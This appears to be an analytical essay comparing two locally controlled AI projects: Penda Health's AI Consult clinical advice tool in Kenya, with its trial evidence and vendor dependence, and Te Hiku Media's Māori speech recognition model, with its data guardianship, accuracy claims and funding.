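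Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They also ignored much of the good advice they got. So Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Penda first had it check records only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also stopped the tool from requiring information that its clinics do not routinely collect, such as children's blood pressure.

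In the first month of the new version, officers still left at least one red warning unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same among officers for whom Penda ran the tool silently, without showing the warnings. Penda then chose an enthusiastic officer in each clinic to promote the tool, coached the others, and told each officer how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate among officers who could see the warnings fell to 20%.

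This was good management, but it makes it harder to say who was in control. Officers could overrule any warning, but Penda counted how often each of them did. All 36 officers who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care. Their enthusiasm is good evidence of ownership as commitment, but they had less control. They could influence the warnings by complaining about them, while Penda's leaders decided to introduce the tool and set the targets for its use. Patients could keep their records out of the research, but Penda's staff and its software supplier designed the tool.

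### Fewer errors on paper

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics had access to the tool. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The results below are for the main period, after the first month.

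| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The treatment figures imply that physicians found a significant error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a useful improvement, but most of the errors remain.

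The physicians judged care from the officers' notes, without seeing the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because the tool prompted them to, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' opinions can also be a poor guide to good care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic that the tool would have advised against, so the clinic's goal and the patient's can differ even in a single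 visit.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. To its credit, it published the weak results for patients along with the better ones.

### The trial that followed

In June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a more independent test, a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu and Mwaniki work at a Kenyan research institute. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, an American health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Penda had closer ties to it, as Korom and a colleague co-wrote the paper and hold stock options in Penda.

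The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups of officers had worked at different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the data were compatible with odds between 45% lower and 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients did better with the tool.

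The trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers planned for enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for a tool that gives advice. They calculated that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend theirs. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have already used AI Consult and learned from it, which would make the measured difference smaller.

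As in the first study, officers with the tool wrote better notes and recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. But they were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at treating high blood pressure. When the physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Nobody offered them extra incentives this time, which may partly explain the weak result.

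The tool may still have helped particular patients. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A few cases like that would matter a great deal to the families but barely change an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

### What Penda could change, and what it would take to leave

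Three organisations control parts of AI Consult. Penda controls the instructions, which are public. EasyClinic, a software company, owns the records system, and OpenAI owns the model. When officers complained that the advice did not match Kenyan guidelines on meningitis or heart attacks, Penda could rewrite the instructions without asking OpenAI, but it could not change how OpenAI trains the model.

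Penda designed the tool to work with any suitable model, and the price gives OpenAI little leverage over Penda. The model cost about four cents per patient in the trial. At that rate, it would cost $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, which Penda could probably pay without free credits. After adjustment, the officers in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. These figures exclude the staff time that went into building the tool and coaching people to use it.

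If Penda left OpenAI, it would keep its instructions and its patients' records. Babyl's closure in Rwanda, by contrast, left health centres without the records of its consultations. Penda would still have to test any replacement model, because the trial provides evidence only about GPT-4o. Penda might find it harder to give up AI altogether. "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this," Korom told TIME.

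Patients depend heavily on Penda's own checks. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, although several Kenyan authorities had approved the research. Penda's staff review every report of possible harm, and in the first study they found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. They also found that an infant in the AI group had died after a visit during the first month. The tool had produced several red warnings, but these were not reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

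### Te Hiku Media and the recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that answers to five Māori tribes. About 71,000 people, or 1.5% of New Zealand's population, speak Māori fluently, after more than a century of pressure to use English. Since 1990, the station has been building an archive that includes interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori at home. It wanted software to transcribe the archive so more people could use it. Large technology companies saw no money in this at the time, according to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a set of slides by Mahelona (2022), one of the station's leaders.

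*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how the station built its model. A community campaign first produced nearly 400 hours of labelled recordings. Language experts then transcribed archive material by hand, and a senior expert reviewed each transcript. The training data eventually grew to about 5,000 hours, some of it in English because many speakers switch between Māori and English.

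The station governs this material with what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone who contributed gave full consent and keeps ownership, and that the licence bars using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Under the version for Te Hiku Media's transcription service, the person or group that submits a recording remains its guardian and decides, according to the customs that apply to the material, whether the station may use it to improve its models. The licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

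A licence can't bind a company that never agreed to it. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on web audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. The station's staff objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Mahelona's slides include advice not to store recordings on free platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

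### A better score that was not good enough

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the station's own test, the rate fell from 27% to 10%. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports 92% accuracy for Māori. It appeared on the website of NVIDIA, the chip company whose software the station used. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports 82% accuracy for speech that mixes Māori and English.

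The station showed its control over its model most clearly when it held back a release. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, explain that many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h". A new version of the model had a lower error rate overall but had begun to transcribe these speakers wrongly, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The language experts would not accept this, so the engineers added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety and over 500 hours of synthetic data that mixed the two languages. They released the model once this had fixed the problem. A multinational company supporting a hundred languages would probably have released the version with the lower overall error rate.

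Control also let the station decide whose speech mattered most. It prioritised the sound of native speakers born before 1930 and accepted slightly worse results for younger first-language speakers and for mixed speech, which fits the goal of restoring the older sound of the language. But learners and younger speakers are the largest groups and the most likely to use the software. The station's test also leans towards the northern dialect, and men dominate the mixed recordings. Māori speakers elsewhere could reasonably want different priorities, so Buiter's question about who "the country" is applies to a language community too.

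### How general models compare

Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, tested openly available models on public recordings in 102 languages. Their results for Māori included these:

| Model | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 40% |
| MMS | 25% |
| Omni 7B | 22% |
| Whisper, retrained for Māori by Singh and colleagues | 20% |

Another recent model, Qwen3, had a rate of 84%, but this rate is not comparable because the researchers did not standardise its transcripts in the same way.

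The station's 10% is not comparable with these figures because the tests are too different. Singh and colleagues used FLEURS, a public collection that Duncan and colleagues had examined and found poor. Its Māori section has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly, and they read sentences translated from English Wikipedia. The translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. The station's model scored worse on FLEURS as it improved at recognising elders' speech.

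Mixed speech can also cause errors in general models. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) describes a test of Whisper on a multilingual interview. One version had an error rate of 26% when the researchers set the language to English, and 41% when it detected the language automatically and identified it as Māori.

The station made its own test for its language community and does not share it, to protect that community's control. Researchers working on Māori can ask to collaborate, but nobody else can check the 10% figure or run the newest commercial models on the same recordings. Others therefore largely have to trust the station's claim to accuracy, as they do with many developers' claims. Outsiders have also halved the errors of a general model, Whisper, by retraining it on public recordings. If a foreign company comes to transcribe Māori better than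 the station can, the case for a local model will have to be based on consent and control.

### What community organisations usually get

Penda and Te Hiku Media are unusual partners for AI specialists because each brought its own problem, data and staff. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied more ordinary partnerships in *Come to us first*. They interviewed 16 people who worked or had worked on 14 AI projects for charities, international organisations or government services, in fields such as health, farming and humanitarian aid. The technical partners were universities, companies and fellowship programmes.

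The interviewees said that funders' agendas and faith in AI shaped the projects from the start. Their organisations contributed expertise and a great deal of work, but the goals of funders and technical teams often came before theirs. Many had expected a working tool, yet only two of the 14 projects had reached the people they were for. The interviewees wanted AI teams to involve them while the idea was still forming. They also wanted to lead projects jointly and wanted more money spent on training the people who would use the systems.

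The sample is small, and some projects were still running, so two in 14 is not a reliable failure rate. The interviewees also spoke for organisations, not for the farmers or patients those organisations serve. Many still valued the projects even after their own goals had shrunk, so a developer could truthfully quote a satisfied partner whose original problem was still unsolved.

### Control and its price

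The two favourable cases differ most in what the users could do without anyone's permission.

| | Penda Health | Te Hiku Media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of purpose | Penda's medical leadership, building on its earlier work | The station, at the request of its elders |
| Power to change the system | Could change the instructions and warnings, but not the model | Could change the data, the model and the date of release |
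| Power to leave | Could switch models after new tests; relies on a supplier's records system | Would keep its recordings and model; relies on public money |
| People with less say | Clinical officers and patients | Younger speakers and those from other regions |

Penda gave up control of the model and got a capable one cheaply. It also chose not to use slower models that reason better, because an officer with a patient in the room needs a quick answer. In the first study, the median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, a delay that matters in a busy clinic. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Other clinics could adopt the same approach, but it would be harder for a rural health post than for Penda, a private urban chain that already had its own engineers and regular quality checks.

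Te Hiku Media needed much more money for its greater control. By 2022 it had raised $15 million, according to Mahelona's slides, or roughly $200 for every fluent speaker of Māori. Much of the money came from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which funds a seven-year project led by the station. A government whose predecessors suppressed the language could therefore set back the work by not renewing a grant. The station also gave up the convenience of building on a general model. According to Best of AI's summary of the Whisper article, the station's staff retrained Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English with much better results, but would not use the model in their services for ethical reasons.

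Few language communities could raise that much. The government-funded project is meant to help by giving smaller Indigenous groups a platform for building their own tools while keeping control of their data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Somebody also has to pay for the computers that run a finished model. Keegan, a university researcher who developed a separate Māori voice model, wants three tribes to be its guardians. A Wellington company has donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.
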